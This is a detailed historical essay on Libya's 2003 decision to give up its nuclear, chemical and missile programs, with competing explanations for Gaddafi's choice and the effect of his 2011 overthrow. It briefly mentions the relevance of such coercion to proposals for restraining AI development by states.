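# Libya's 2003 abandonment of its weapons programs and what it implies for restraining AI by pressure

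## What Libya had, how the talks went and what was removed

On 19 December 2003, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range ballistic missiles, and would let inspectors check that it had done so. Muammar Gaddafi had ruled since a coup in 1969 and had wanted a nuclear bomb for nearly as long. The announcement followed nine months of secret talks with the United States and Britain, more than two decades of American sanctions, and American air strikes in 1986.

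People still argue over Libya's decision to disarm, partly because they disagree about what moved Gaddafi. The Arms Control Association's *Libya Vows to Dismantle WMD Program* recorded that within weeks the White House was pointing to the invasion of Iraq, while the British foreign secretary, Jack Straw, pointed to six or seven years of patient diplomacy. In 2011 Gaddafi fell to a rebellion with Western air support, which made the bargain look much worse to other governments under pressure to disarm. The case also bears on proposals to restrain the development of artificial intelligence through sanctions, denial of advanced chips or threats of sabotage. These proposals assume that outsiders can make a state stop a program it values, as they apparently did in Libya.

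In the study of coercion, *deterrence* means trying to stop a state from acting. *Compellence* means using threats or punishment to make a state do something, or undo what it has already done. *Coercive diplomacy* is compellence by limited means, such as sanctions or small-scale force, combined with negotiation and kept short of full-scale war. The aim in Libya was *rollback*, the surrender of a weapons program already under way. A threat also needs an *assurance*, a stated or implied promise that the target will escape punishment if it complies, because a ruler who expects an attack whether or not he disarms has little reason to disarm.

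### The weapons programs

Gaddafi first tried to buy a finished bomb. *They Will Laugh at Us*, by the political scientist Reid Pauly, lists failed approaches to China in 1970, Pakistan in 1977 and India in 1978. During the 1970s Libya also gave Pakistan's nuclear program between $100 million and $500 million in return for "full access", but seems to have received only some training for its staff. Libya ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, bought a research reactor from the Soviet Union, and imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate (yellowcake) from Niger. American pressure blocked a Belgian deal for a uranium conversion plant and an Argentine deal for equipment to extract plutonium.

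That left the black market, chiefly A. Q. Khan, the former head of Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant, who ran a smuggling network across several continents. Libyan officials first met Khan in January 1984. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear sites, Khan offered centrifuge technology and the Libyans judged it beyond their means, but Pauly writes that Khan turned them down. The Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* reported that Libya admitted to this meeting only after members of the network had given inspectors information inconsistent with its first account. A later deal, around 1990, disappointed the Libyans because the designs were outdated.

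Libya came back to the network in 1995. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), it bought 20 complete centrifuges of an older type, the L-1, and parts for 200 more in 1997, then two of the more advanced L-2 type in September 2000. It also placed an order for L-2 machines that grew to 10,000. Pauly puts the price of the complete plant at $100 million to $200 million. In late 2001 or early 2002 the network also supplied drawings for a nuclear warhead. The Congressional Research Service's *Disarming Libya* cites one source for the view that the drawings closely resembled a 1960s Chinese design, and a report that key parts were missing.

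A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas fast enough to slightly separate the lighter uranium needed for a bomb from the heavier kind. Each machine separates only a little, so a plant pipes thousands of them together in chains called cascades. The plant needs a steady supply of the gas, a precisely made rotor for every machine, and vacuum equipment, drive systems and piping.

Libya was well short of this. By Pauly's account, it had one nine-machine cascade working in 2002 and two larger ones, of 19 and 64 machines, unfinished. According to the IAEA's 2008 report, however, none of the cascades was complete when Libya moved the equipment in April 2002 for secrecy. Libya said it had never put uranium through any of them, and it had enriched none. Parts for the 10,000 L-2 machines began arriving in December 2002, but no rotors came with them, and the IAEA's May 2004 report describes crates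 still unopened that January. Libya was also short of uranium hexafluoride gas. It had ordered 20 tonnes from the network and received about two, and its own conversion plant, which had come from Japan without assembly instructions, could not make any.

Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, said in December 2003 that Libya's nuclear program was at a very early stage and several years from a weapon. Abraham (2004), in *Remarks By United States Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham*, spoke of a project that could yield material for several bombs a year, but Libya had only ordered the plant that could do this. The IAEA concluded in 2008 that Libya lacked the capability to design or make weapon components, and it found no sign that anyone had worked from the warhead drawings. Pauly disputes some historians' conclusion that Gaddafi traded away junk. Libya was still paying for warhead designs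 and a full enrichment plant around 2002, and its leaders believed they were only a few years from success. Even so, Gaddafi sacrificed less by giving up an unfinished program than he would have by handing over a working weapon.

The chemical program was further along. Libya had made mustard agent, a blistering poison, at a plant in Rabta between 1980 and 1990. Its missiles were mostly ageing Soviet Scud-Bs, though it was developing longer-range ones with North Korean help. American and British experts found no concrete evidence of an existing biological weapons program.

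### The pressure before 2003

The United States put Libya on its first list of state sponsors of terrorism in 1979 and embargoed its crude oil in 1982. In January 1986 President Reagan froze Libyan assets and made the sanctions comprehensive. That April, after Libyan-backed bombers had killed three people at a West Berlin nightclub popular with American soldiers, US aircraft struck military sites in Libya and one of Gaddafi's homes. Libyan terrorism continued after the strikes. On 21 December 1988 a Libyan bomb destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing all 259 people aboard, including 189 Americans.

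In November 1991 the United States and Britain indicted two Libyan intelligence agents for the Lockerbie bombing. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions in 1992 and tightened them in 1993. The sanctions backed American and British demands that Libya surrender the suspects, accept responsibility, disclose what it knew, compensate the families and stop supporting terrorists. None of these demands concerned weapons. In August 1998 the two governments said explicitly that UN sanctions would end if Libya gave up the suspects, while America's own sanctions would stay tied to Libya's weapons programs. Libya handed the men over in April 1999 and the UN suspended its sanctions. The Security Council formally lifted them in September 2003, once Libya had accepted responsibility and agreed to pay compensation. The United States abstained from the vote and kept its own sanctions in place.

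The timing of Libya's purchases makes it harder to argue that sanctions alone led it to give up its weapons programs. Libya revived its nuclear program in 1995, while UN sanctions were in full force, and placed its largest order after they were suspended. The sanctions did restrict what Libya could buy. Hart and Kile, in *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles*, find that they hampered missile development between 1992 and 1999, although Libya partly evaded them through companies in China, India and the former Yugoslavia.

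### The secret talks of 2003

American, British and Libyan officials began meeting in secret in May 1999. The Americans suspended the talks because they feared leaks during the 2000 election. When the talks resumed in October 2001, the Libyans cooperated against terrorism but still said little about anything nuclear.

In March 2003, Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and his intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, told British intelligence that Libya wished to "clear the air" about its weapons and asked the British to involve the Americans. The fullest account of what followed is *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey 2017), by a former member of President Bush's National Security Council staff who interviewed nine American, British and IAEA officials. A British officer flew to Washington with the message as the Iraq war began on 20 March. Days later, Bush and the British prime minister,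 Tony Blair, agreed at Camp David to test the offer through their intelligence services. Stephen Kappes of the CIA and Mark Allen of MI6 took on the task.

They met Kusa in Geneva in mid-April. Kusa eventually conceded that Libya had violated almost every arms control treaty it had signed. He suggested it would end the programs, but wanted a sign of good faith first. Kappes replied that the United States would offer nothing before it could verify. Two more meetings in Europe, in late May and in August, with Saif al-Islam present, stalled on the same point, but the August meeting led to an invitation to see Gaddafi.

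Gaddafi met Kappes and Allen in early September in an office that American bombs had hit in 1986. He opened with a tirade of nearly fifteen minutes, then calmed down and said that he wanted to "clean the file". The suggestion of inspections agitated him again, but he allowed that "visits" by technical experts might be acceptable. Pauly adds that when Kappes asked about the weapons, Gaddafi angrily denied having them.

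By then the CIA had penetrated Khan's network and knew that a German-owned freighter, the BBC China, was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. On 3 October, with German and Italian consent, the ship docked at Taranto, where the authorities removed five forty-foot containers listed on the manifest as "used machine parts". American officials later credited the Proliferation Security Initiative, a new arrangement among states to stop such cargoes. George Tenet, then CIA director, wrote that the initiative had almost nothing to do with the seizure. Tobey thinks it made the seizure easier but accepts that the seizure would almost certainly have happened anyway. Bush and Blair decided to tell the Libyans privately. The public learned of the seizure only at the end of December, when the State Department confirmed a newspaper story, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for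 Libya* (2004).

On 7 October the Libyans in Tripoli learned what had happened to their cargo. Accounts differ on who told them. Tobey mentions a single British officer. Pauly names only Allen in his list of meetings, but writes in his narrative that Allen and Kappes flew in together. The Libyans said that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began. They also finally agreed to let in a team of American and British experts.

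The first technical visit ran from 19 to 29 October. Nobody had properly briefed the Libyan staff, and some of them seemed to suspect that Gaddafi was testing their loyalty. The visitors won a few grudging concessions by packing their bags and threatening to leave. When the Libyans showed them one version of the Scud missile, the visitors asked where the Scud-Cs were. They learned a good deal about missiles and chemical weapons, but the Libyans still maintained that they had only ever wanted nuclear power.

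On 20 November, at a small hotel in the English Cotswolds, Kappes produced a compact disc of a February 2002 conversation, bugged by the CIA, between Khan and Matuq Matuq, the head of Libya's nuclear program. A Libyan transcript that British journalists found after Gaddafi's fall records Kappes handing the disc to Kusa. Tobey says only that a confrontation took place in late November, and Pauly's list does not identify the Libyans present. The Libyans agreed to a second visit.

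That visit, from 1 to 12 December, settled the main questions of fact. The Libyans acknowledged a nuclear weapons program, revealed their uranium hexafluoride, admitted to 25 tons of mustard agent and smaller amounts of nerve agent, and produced the warhead drawings. In Pauly's view, the Libyans had consistently confessed in the preceding months only what the other side could show it already knew. The public announcement came a week after the visit, following hard bargaining in London over the wording and a telephone call from Blair to Gaddafi.

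### Removal and verification

The IAEA had known nothing of the enrichment program until Libya briefed ElBaradei on 20 December. A joint American and British team handled the removal, while the IAEA sealed and sampled nuclear items and checked Libya's declarations. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects compliance with the treaty banning those weapons, received Libya's chemical declaration in March 2004.

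The most sensitive items left first, on a US Air Force C-17 that flew about 55,000 pounds of cargo to Knoxville, Tennessee. Tobey's earlier account in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2014) gives the landing date as 26 January. UPI (2004), citing the White House on the day, reported that it landed on Tuesday 27 January, which is also the date Abraham gives for the removal. The plane carried centrifuge parts, missile guidance sets, the warhead drawings and, according to the US Department of Energy's *NNSA Presidential Directed Mission* (2004), four cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, which went on by road to the Y-12 nuclear complex at Oak Ridge. Abraham said the load was less than 5 percent by weight of what the United States was recovering, which implies a total of about 500 tonnes or more. Most of the material followed by ship in March.

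The main quantities, from Tobey, Hart and Kile, and the IAEA, were these:

| Item | Quantity | Destination or fate |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium hexafluoride | About 2 tonnes | Oak Ridge, by air, January 2004 |
| Centrifuge components | Enough for thousands of machines | United States, by air and sea, January to March 2004 |
| Maraging steel, a strong alloy used in centrifuges | 38 tons | United States, by sea, March 2004 |
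| Scud-C missiles and launchers | No figure given | United States, by sea, March 2004 |
| Yellowcake | 6,367 drums | Storage at Sabha in southern Libya, after an IAEA count |
| Empty chemical bombs | 3,563 | Destruction in Libya |
| Mustard agent | 23.62 tonnes | Storage at a remote site in Libya, for later destruction |
| Chemical weapon precursors | More than 3,000 tonnes | Later destruction |

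The uranium conversion plant also went to the United States, by sea in March according to Tobey, in late January according to the IAEA.

Donald Mahley, who led the American side of the removal, found the Libyans far more helpful than Iraq had been to UN inspectors. When his team asked to see a place, it nearly always got there quickly. In March 2004 the IAEA's board found Libya in breach of its safeguards agreement. ElBaradei (2004) told the Security Council that the board had reported the breach "for information purposes only" and had commended Libya for putting it right. In *Completion of Verification Work in Libya*, DeSutter (2004) told Congress on 22 September that the American verification work was "essentially complete". Bush had withdrawn some sanctions two days earlier.

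Some gaps remained. The BBC China seizure had missed one container of L-2 parts, which turned up in Libya in March 2004. The Libyans reported it themselves. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA: Questions Remain About Libya* noted that other goods Libya had ordered were unaccounted for, and that officials in Washington feared someone else had them. Inspectors also could not establish whether Libya had ever held further weapon drawings, which the IAEA called "practically impossible" to prove or disprove. In 2008 the agency concluded that Libya's statements were "not inconsistent" with its findings. The agency uses this phrase, which is weaker than "consistent", when nothing credible contradicts a country's statements but there is too little information to confirm all of them.

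The clear failure involved chemical weapons. After Gaddafi's overthrow in 2011, the interim government announced that it had found several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent, which Gaddafi's government had never declared and the American and British teams had missed. A likely reason is that Libya had produced its mustard agent at home, whereas nearly all its nuclear equipment had come from abroad, so inspectors could check Libya's account of the nuclear program with suppliers and members of Khan's network. Libya was open about what the Americans and British could already prove, which did little to help them find weapons they didn't know about.

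Even the declared chemical stocks took years to destroy. Almost a decade after the declaration, by Tobey's count, only about half of the agents and precursors were gone, because American and international attention had shifted to other crises and Libya itself had slid into violence. In February 2014, the new Libyan government announced that it had destroyed the last of the chemical weapons, but hundreds of tonnes of precursors remained.

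## Why Gaddafi agreed: four explanations and the evidence

### Fear of attack

When President Bush ran for re-election in 2004, nobody had found banned weapons in Iraq, and his administration presented Libya's disarmament as a benefit of the war. Bush said in a debate that Libya had understood "that America and others will enforce doctrine", meaning his doctrine of preemptive force. Vice President Dick Cheney liked to tell audiences that Gaddafi gave up his weapons "five days after we dug Saddam out of his hole". Robert Joseph, the White House official who led the American side in the final talks in London, sensed that Saddam Hussein's capture weighed heavily on the Libyans, according to Tobey.

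The more serious version of the claim, which doesn't depend on those five days, is that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 a secret weapons program no longer protected Gaddafi and had become the most likely reason for an American attack on him. National Review (2003) made this case within two weeks of the announcement, quoting Libya's foreign minister, Abdul Rahman Shalgham: "These are no longer defense capabilities in light of the current circumstances." Shalgham also recalled that in 2001 Bush had sent a message through Algeria's president that Libya could get rid of its weapons or Bush would destroy them himself. Stephen Kappes, the CIA's negotiator, thought the Libyans were deeply impressed when the Americans then overthrew the Taliban with a small force. By 2003 graffiti in Tripoli read "Today, Saddam. Tomorrow, Qaddafi".

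### Sanctions and a negotiated exchange

Officials who had dealt with Libya before the war explained Gaddafi's decision differently. Indyk, who had led the Clinton administration's secret talks with Libya in 1999 and 2000, argued in *The Iraq War did not Force Gadaffi's Hand* (2004) that economic trouble had already brought Gaddafi to the table by then. In his account, Gaddafi had mismanaged his oil revenue and sanctions kept out the technology he needed to pump more oil, so he had to repair relations with Washington.

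In *Why Libya Gave Up on the Bomb*, Leverett (2004), who had worked on Libya at the State Department, stressed the offer that went with the pressure. In 2001 American and British diplomats gave the Libyans a "script" of what to do and say about Lockerbie, and promised to end UN sanctions permanently in return. Leverett saw the weapons agreement as a second exchange of the same kind, in which Libya would give up its weapons programs and the United States would lift its own sanctions. Some of Bush's officials also rejected the Iraq explanation. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, said Saddam's capture "didn't have anything to do" with Libya's decision. The American Conservative's *Iraq and Libya* quotes a similar denial from Paul Pillar, who had taken part in the diplomacy.

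Jentleson and Whytock's *Who “Won” Libya?* develops this view into a theory and applies it to three periods of American policy. It holds that a target gives way when the harm it faces for refusing and the reward for complying together outweigh what it gains by refusing and loses by complying. A coercer's policy should meet three tests. *Proportionality* means that the demands fit the means, because sanctions and limited strikes may change a government's policy but are unlikely to make it give up power. *Reciprocity* means that both sides understand which reward goes with which concession, so that the target neither expects the reward for nothing nor suspects that it will never arrive. *Credibility* means that the target believes it will suffer for refusing.

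| Period | Proportionality | Reciprocity | Credibility | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–88 | No: Reagan wanted Gaddafi gone but had limited means | No | Yes: air strikes | Failure |
| 1989–98 | Yes: demands limited to policy | No: Washington rebuffed Libyan approaches in 1992 | Yes: UN sanctions, threats against chemical plants | Mixed |
| 1999–2003 | Yes | Yes: sanctions relief in steps | Yes: sanctions, intelligence, force | Success |

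Jentleson and Whytock also look at politics inside the target. Elites who would lose from a concession act as "circuit breakers" and block outside pressure, while those who would gain act as "transmission belts" and carry it to the ruler. In the 1980s Gaddafi's revolutionary committees suppressed opposition at home, and Libya found other buyers for its oil. In the 1990s the economy shrank by 30 percent in 1993, inflation reached 50 percent in 1994, army officers attempted a coup, and Islamist attacks killed about 600 people between 1995 and 1998. Officials who wanted foreign investment quarreled with those who wanted to keep defying the West, and in 1998 Gaddafi sided with the first group. They could point to the oil industry, which ran on American equipment. The head of the national oil company said in 1999 that his people were reconditioning discarded parts from junkyards.

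Gaddafi gave way when oil money was coming in again, which complicates the economic argument. Libya's oil revenue averaged almost $12 billion a year from 2000 through 2003, about twice the 1998 figure. Jentleson and Whytock reply that Libya still needed American technology and investment, and that the people who stood to gain from them had become the stronger faction. On that reading, sanctions gave Gaddafi a good reason to want normal relations but did not force him to agree. They count military force as one cause, but "probably not the most important one".

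In the master's thesis *The Libyan Conversion in Three Acts*, Blakely (2010), an American marine officer, challenged both the military and the sanctions explanations. If the invasion of Iraq was enough to make Gaddafi yield, why had the 1986 bombing of Libya's two largest cities not done so? And if sanctions were enough, why had the heavier sanctions of 1992 to 1999 failed?

### Whether compliance would be safe

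Reid Pauly argues in *They Will Laugh at Us* that Libya already felt enough pain and fear, but did not believe that giving in would end them. He calls this problem the *assurance dilemma*, in which what makes a threat believable can make the promise to withhold punishment less believable. For example, a government that has just overthrown one dictator has shown the next that it can overthrow him too, which makes it harder to persuade him that it won't.

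In Pauly's account, Libya did not take American threats seriously until 1986 because it counted on Soviet protection. The air strikes that April ended that confidence, but by then the United States wanted Gaddafi out of power. No assurance can make such a demand acceptable, since the target cannot comply and survive. Pauly thinks Washington dropped this aim only in 1998. Jentleson and Whytock date the change to around 1991, when the first President Bush suspended covert efforts to overthrow Gaddafi. If they are right, Libya kept building its program for several years under demands Gaddafi could have survived, and Pauly's explanation may hold only until about 1991.

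Once the Americans were willing to leave Gaddafi in power, they had to convince him of it. Pauly identifies three things that helped. The first was separating the Lockerbie dispute from the one over weapons. While the two were entangled, Libya could give way on one and still be punished for the other. The August 1998 offer tied each set of sanctions to a different dispute, so Libya could settle one at a time. The United States and Britain made the offer partly because support for the UN sanctions was crumbling. Russia, the Arab League and the Organization of African Unity all wanted a compromise over the trial. Gaddafi still asked for guarantees before he handed over the suspects, and in February 1999 the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, passed on a promise that the trial would "not be used to undermine the Libyan regime".

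The Americans and British also kept *spoilers* away from the weapons talks. A spoiler is anyone, inside or outside the coercing government, who could wreck a bargain or punish the target after it complies. The chief spoiler in Washington was John Bolton, the undersecretary of state for arms control, who had wanted Bush to name Libya as part of the "axis of evil". The White House kept him out at British urging. Even Colin Powell, the secretary of state, heard of the talks only in September 2003. Israel, which could have bombed Libyan sites, heard nothing. Tobey recounts that Kappes was waiting for the Libyans in a Geneva hotel in April when Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, walked into the breakfast room. Kappes's British colleague hurried off to steer the Libyans to another floor.

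Secrecy clearly made the talks easier to protect. It is harder to show that secrecy reassured Gaddafi, and Pauly concedes that there is less direct evidence of how the Libyans interpreted these efforts. The Libyans did worry about whom they were dealing with, and at one point they insisted on meeting someone who was not an undercover intelligence officer and could speak for the whole British government. Britain sent a senior diplomat.

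Sharing intelligence with the Libyans was the third thing that helped. Gaddafi feared that a confession would give the Americans their case for war. "They will laugh at us and document that we have WMD," he told Shalgham. A confession gave away less once Kappes and his British counterpart had shown the Libyans what the two governments already knew.

### A program with little to lose

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006, doubts that Gaddafi gave up much. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, she describes the nuclear program as a series of initiatives that collapsed one after another, largely because the Libyan state was too weak to run them. Pauly quotes another political scientist, Jacques Hymans, who blamed Libya's failure on purchases that came with "some assembly required". On this view, Gaddafi gave up a failed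 program in exchange for the end of sanctions, and moderate pressure would have been enough. Some of the officials Braut-Hegghammer met also said that it hadn't been much of a program and that Libya had got a lot for it.

Gaddafi's decision depended on what he believed the program was worth. His son Saif al-Islam and Matuq Matuq, the program's head, both told Braut-Hegghammer that Libya had been five years from a weapon. She considers this clearly unrealistic, but notes that if they believed it, they also believed they were giving up a real option. Pauly bases his reply on the same distinction between the program's actual progress and what the Libyans believed about it, and on Libya's spending of hundreds of millions of dollars.

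The spending is better evidence than the estimates officials gave after the deal, because those officials thought Libya had received too little in return and so had a reason to exaggerate what it had sacrificed. The spending is still an imperfect guide to Gaddafi's own view, because the program had other supporters, including groups in the military and officials who allegedly profited from the black-market purchases.

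### A worked illustration

A small calculation shows how the four explanations fit together. Suppose a government has a program worth V to it. If it defies a threat, it keeps the program but suffers a punishment C with probability p, so it can expect V − pC. If it complies, it gets a reward B but may suffer the punishment anyway, with probability q, so it can expect B − qC. It complies when the second amount is larger, which means when

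B + (p − q)C > V.

The following numbers are an illustration and not an estimate for Libya. Let V = 40, B = 10 and C = 100.

| p | q | B + (p − q)C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 30 | Defies |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 30 | Defies |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 70 | Complies |

The threat is much more believable in the second row than in the first, perhaps because the coercer has invaded a neighbor. But the government now expects punishment whether or not it complies, so it has no more reason to comply than before. In the third row, the coercer has kept the threat and made compliance safer.

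Bush and Cheney's explanation concerns p, and Pauly's concerns q. Indyk and Leverett stress the cost of sanctions and the reward for ending them, which C and B represent. Braut-Hegghammer and Hymans argue in effect that V was small. With V = 25, the government would comply even in the first row. Force can also succeed without any new assurance if it raises p by more than it raises q. If p were 0.7 and q were 0.3, the left side would be 50 and the government would comply. So the dispute is partly about whether the Iraq war made Gaddafi think that disarming would save him or that he was doomed either way.

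### The explanations against the dates

The offer that Indyk reported from May 1999 is strong evidence that Gaddafi wanted a settlement well before the Iraq war. Libya's representatives said they were ready to put everything on the table, but specifically offered to join the treaty banning chemical weapons and open Libya's facilities to inspection. Indyk's team did not pursue this because Lockerbie took priority and, in his words, the nuclear program "barely existed". Libya had not yet placed its largest centrifuge order. The offer therefore only partly supports the sanctions-and-diplomacy view. Gaddafi was willing to trade something for better relations in 1999, but nobody found out whether that included the nuclear program.

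In late 2001 or early 2002 Libya paid Khan's network for the complete enrichment plant. Gaddafi was frightened at the time and was asking Arab leaders to vouch for him in Washington. He also had a diplomatic way out. William Burns led the American side when talks resumed in October 2001. He repeated that American sanctions would end if Libya gave up its weapons, and said that Washington had no interest in overthrowing Gaddafi. Burns found the Libyans "nervous about hidden agendas from us".

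The payment counts against the idea that fear alone, or the promise of sanctions relief alone, was enough, and against the view that Gaddafi thought the program worthless. It fits Pauly's account well, in which Libya believed the threat but still made the purchase as insurance. But Gaddafi may instead have expected the purchase to stay secret, in which case he may have discounted the threat.

The best evidence for the force view is Libya's approach to British intelligence in March 2003, as the Iraq war was about to begin. Leverett objected that the war had not yet started. This objection is weak, because the preparations were obvious and a threat can frighten someone before anyone acts on it. A better objection is that the contacts began earlier. Dirk Vandewalle, a specialist on Libya writing for the Carnegie Endowment, traced the back-channel diplomacy to almost two years before the war.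 A British minister raised the subject of weapons with Gaddafi in August 2002, and Blair wrote to him about them that autumn, though by then Washington was already threatening Iraq.

Libya's next actions also don't look like those of a ruler whom the war had scared into surrender. The Americans took Baghdad in April. The Libyans went on resisting inspections through the summer, Gaddafi denied having weapons in September, and centrifuge parts were still on their way to him in October. Saif al-Islam said his father had "suspected an ambush", in which the West would take away his deterrent and give him nothing in return. The war probably helped persuade Gaddafi to negotiate, but then made him more afraid of what would happen if he confessed.

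After centrifuge parts were seized on the BBC China in October, Bolton, who did not know about the talks, planned a press conference. George Tenet, the CIA director, stopped him so that the negotiators could show the Libyans the evidence at a private meeting. Within two weeks of that meeting, American and British experts were in Libya. Jentleson and Whytock think the episode made the Americans and British more credible, because the Libyans saw how much their opponents knew. Pauly thinks it also reassured the Libyans, because the Americans and British could have made a public case against Libya and chose not to. Saif al-Islam later said that this discretion had reassured his father.

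Both effects are plausible, and the evidence does not separate them. Kappes combined them in November, when he gave the Libyans the recording of Khan and Matuq. According to the Libyan transcript, he said that in other circumstances Powell might have talked about it at the UN. He then delivered a message from Bush expressing a "personal desire for friendship".

Cheney's five-day account fits the chronology poorly. American troops captured Saddam on 13 December, the day after the second group of experts finished its visit, and by then the Libyans had produced their warhead drawings. Pauly writes that the capture made Gaddafi hesitate, and that Libya suggested postponing the announcement and asked for assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him. Blair then telephoned Gaddafi. Tobey dates the call to 18 December, while Pauly gives the 17th in his text and the 18th in his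 list of meetings.

Blair and Gaddafi spoke for about half an hour. Gaddafi did not want to look as though he had given in to Washington, and he feared that the Americans would attack once he admitted to having the weapons. Blair promised that both governments would respond positively if Gaddafi was clear about the programs and his determination to eliminate them. Libya announced its decision on 19 December.

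Of these events, the hesitation and the call support Pauly most strongly, because Gaddafi delayed when his fear grew and agreed after he received a promise. They do not prove that fear had no effect, since without it Gaddafi might have been less interested in Blair's promise. His worry about appearing to capitulate was also as much about pride as safety. The promise was weak, since the Libyans had wanted a security guarantee and, as Braut-Hegghammer reports in her Wilson Center essay, did not get one. Saif al-Islam told her that one of his father's hardest considerations was the risk that Western powers would one day back a popular uprising against him. Gaddafi seems to have decided that compliance was safe enough, though he still saw some risk in it.

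### Gaps in the record

Libya is one case, and most of the pressures on it overlapped, so their effects are hard to separate. Blakely tried to do so by comparing 2003 with two earlier changes in Libyan policy, the sharp drop in its military adventures in 1987 and the surrender of the Lockerbie suspects in 1999. He found that American pressure worked best when it aggravated a problem Libya already had. This finding makes single-cause explanations less likely, but the comparison cannot show what Gaddafi would have done in 2003 without the Iraq war.

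Most of the witnesses also had something to defend. Bush and Cheney were seeking re-election, while Indyk and Leverett were defending diplomacy they had taken part in. Joseph published his own account in 2009, and the National Institute for Public Policy's *The Libyan Experience* advertises it as a first-hand record of a nonproliferation success. Tobey served on Bush's staff and relies heavily on Tenet's memoir for the early talks. The Libyans did not want to seem to have acted out of fear, and many of those Braut-Hegghammer interviewed already regretted the deal.

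Documents could correct some of this, but few are available. Pauly notes that scholars have access to few American records, and secrecy may have limited what was written down, since the negotiators never received formal written orders. Nobody knows what became of the Libyan government's papers after the 2011 civil war. Ndzana Ndzana (2024), in *Understanding coercive nuclear reversal dynamics*, could not interview participants for his chapter on Libya because many had died or were too old to answer questions. The assurance view depends on how likely Gaddafi thought an attack would be if he disarmed, and the evidence for that comes mostly from his son and from the people who were trying to persuade him.

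## What Gaddafi's overthrow did to the bargain

### Promises and rewards

During the 2003 talks, the Libyans asked for non-aggression pacts and other security guarantees. According to *They Will Laugh at Us*, the Americans and British answered that Libya had to give up its weapons before they would offer any. Neither government put a guarantee in writing that year. On the day of Libya's announcement, Bush said that leaders who abandoned such weapons would find "an open path to better relations" with the United States, and Blair said Libya's actions entitled it to rejoin the international community. Braut-Hegghammer reports in her Wilson Center essay that the negotiators also signaled they were willing to sell Libya military equipment. It remains unclear exactly what the negotiators promised, or what the Libyans thought they had heard.

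Libya received most of what Bush and Blair had publicly announced. Davenport and Atlas (2018), in *‘Libya Model’ Upsets Summit Planning*, date the lifting of American sanctions to 2004. Pauly puts the main step in April 2005, but the earlier year fits better with Bush's withdrawal of further sanctions in September 2004. The United States restored full diplomatic relations in May 2006 and took Libya off its list of terrorism sponsors by the end of June. In October 2007 Libya won a term on the UN Security Council, which had imposed sanctions on it fifteen years earlier.

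Britain went further than the United States, which never signed a similar security agreement with Libya. On 26 June 2006, Britain and Libya signed a "Joint Letter on Peace and Security" in which each pledged not to threaten or use force against the other's "territorial integrity or political independence". They also agreed to settle their differences through dialogue and direct negotiation.

The Libyans were unhappy with the bargain long before 2011. Ludovica Castelli, a nuclear historian writing for the Stimson Center, dates their frustration to late 2004, when the weapons systems and security assurances they expected had not arrived and the United States was lifting trade restrictions slowly. Libya's requests for help with civil nuclear power also ran into trouble. The officials Braut-Hegghammer met in 2005 and 2006 said they felt cheated. The deal had not revived the economy as they had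 hoped, other governments still treated them as second-class participants at international meetings, and they resented Western talk that Gaddafi had disarmed for fear of ending up like Saddam Hussein. In Braut-Hegghammer's view, it was already clear by then that other states would hesitate to follow Libya.

### The decision to intervene in 2011

In early 2011 Libyans joined the wave of protests across the Arab world, and Gaddafi's forces attacked them. The UN Security Council authorized military action to protect civilians. Before NATO aircraft began bombing, Obama publicly offered Gaddafi "one last chance" to pull back his troops. Obama later said that another day's delay could have meant a massacre in Benghazi, the center of the revolt (Mahamad 2025, *The Libya Model Disarmament*). Rebels captured and killed Gaddafi that October.

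Pauly searched the memoirs of Obama and several of his officials for discussion of the 2003 bargain when they decided to intervene, and found very little. At the crucial meeting, Obama went around the table, and none of the senior officials seems to have mentioned it, including those who opposed intervention, such as Defense Secretary Robert Gates and Vice President Joe Biden. Obama then turned to the junior staff, a few of whom worried that attacking Libya might convince countries like Iran that they needed nuclear weapons. Obama reports this in one sentence, and the discussion moved on to the protests in the Arab world. William Burns, who had negotiated with the Libyans in 2001, writes in his memoir that Gaddafi stuck "to his part of our deal on terrorism and the nuclear issue".

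Memoirs are weak evidence of what people did not say, and most of the memoirs Pauly names are by people who favored the intervention. But the New York Times interviewed more than half a dozen participants and also heard that nobody had debated what message the attack would send to other states under pressure to disarm. The official records may still show otherwise.

If this account is right, the bargain failed in a way the negotiators of 2003 had not guarded against. They had worked hard to exclude people who might wreck the deal on purpose, such as John Bolton. Eight years later a different administration was in office, and most of its senior officials had made Gaddafi no promise and were thinking about Benghazi. To judge the risk of complying, a ruler therefore has to guess at the priorities of future governments.

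### Whether the West broke its word

Pauly writes that both governments reneged, Britain on its written commitments of 2006 and the United States on the assurance it had given to get the deal. Högklint (2025), in *The Four (not so noble) Truths about Nuclear Governance*, also counts Libya as a case of unkept commitments, but puts much of the blame on the slow rewards and on the Western claim that the Iraq war had forced Gaddafi to disarm. Högklint accepts that helping a revolt against an authoritarian government sets no bad precedent in itself, but argues that helping the Libyan revolt looked like the last step of a plot because Libya had received so little in the years before.

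Defenders of the intervention can argue that it didn't break the 2003 agreement, because the agreement dealt with weapons and nobody attacked Gaddafi over weapons after he gave them up. NATO intervened because he was killing protesters, and it had a UN mandate. Bush and Blair had never promised to leave him alone whatever he did to his own people.

This defense is mostly convincing for the American promises. Bush had offered better relations, and Libya got them. Burns had told the Libyans in 2001 that Washington had no interest in regime change, but that was a statement of policy and did not bind later presidents. The defense is less convincing for the British letter. The letter's language on force closely follows the UN Charter, which already bound Britain and allows force authorized by the Security Council, so a British lawyer could argue that the letter carried the same exception. But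 the Council had authorized force to protect civilians, and the campaign ended with the fall of the government. Anyone who says Britain kept its word has to show that protecting civilians required bringing down the government.

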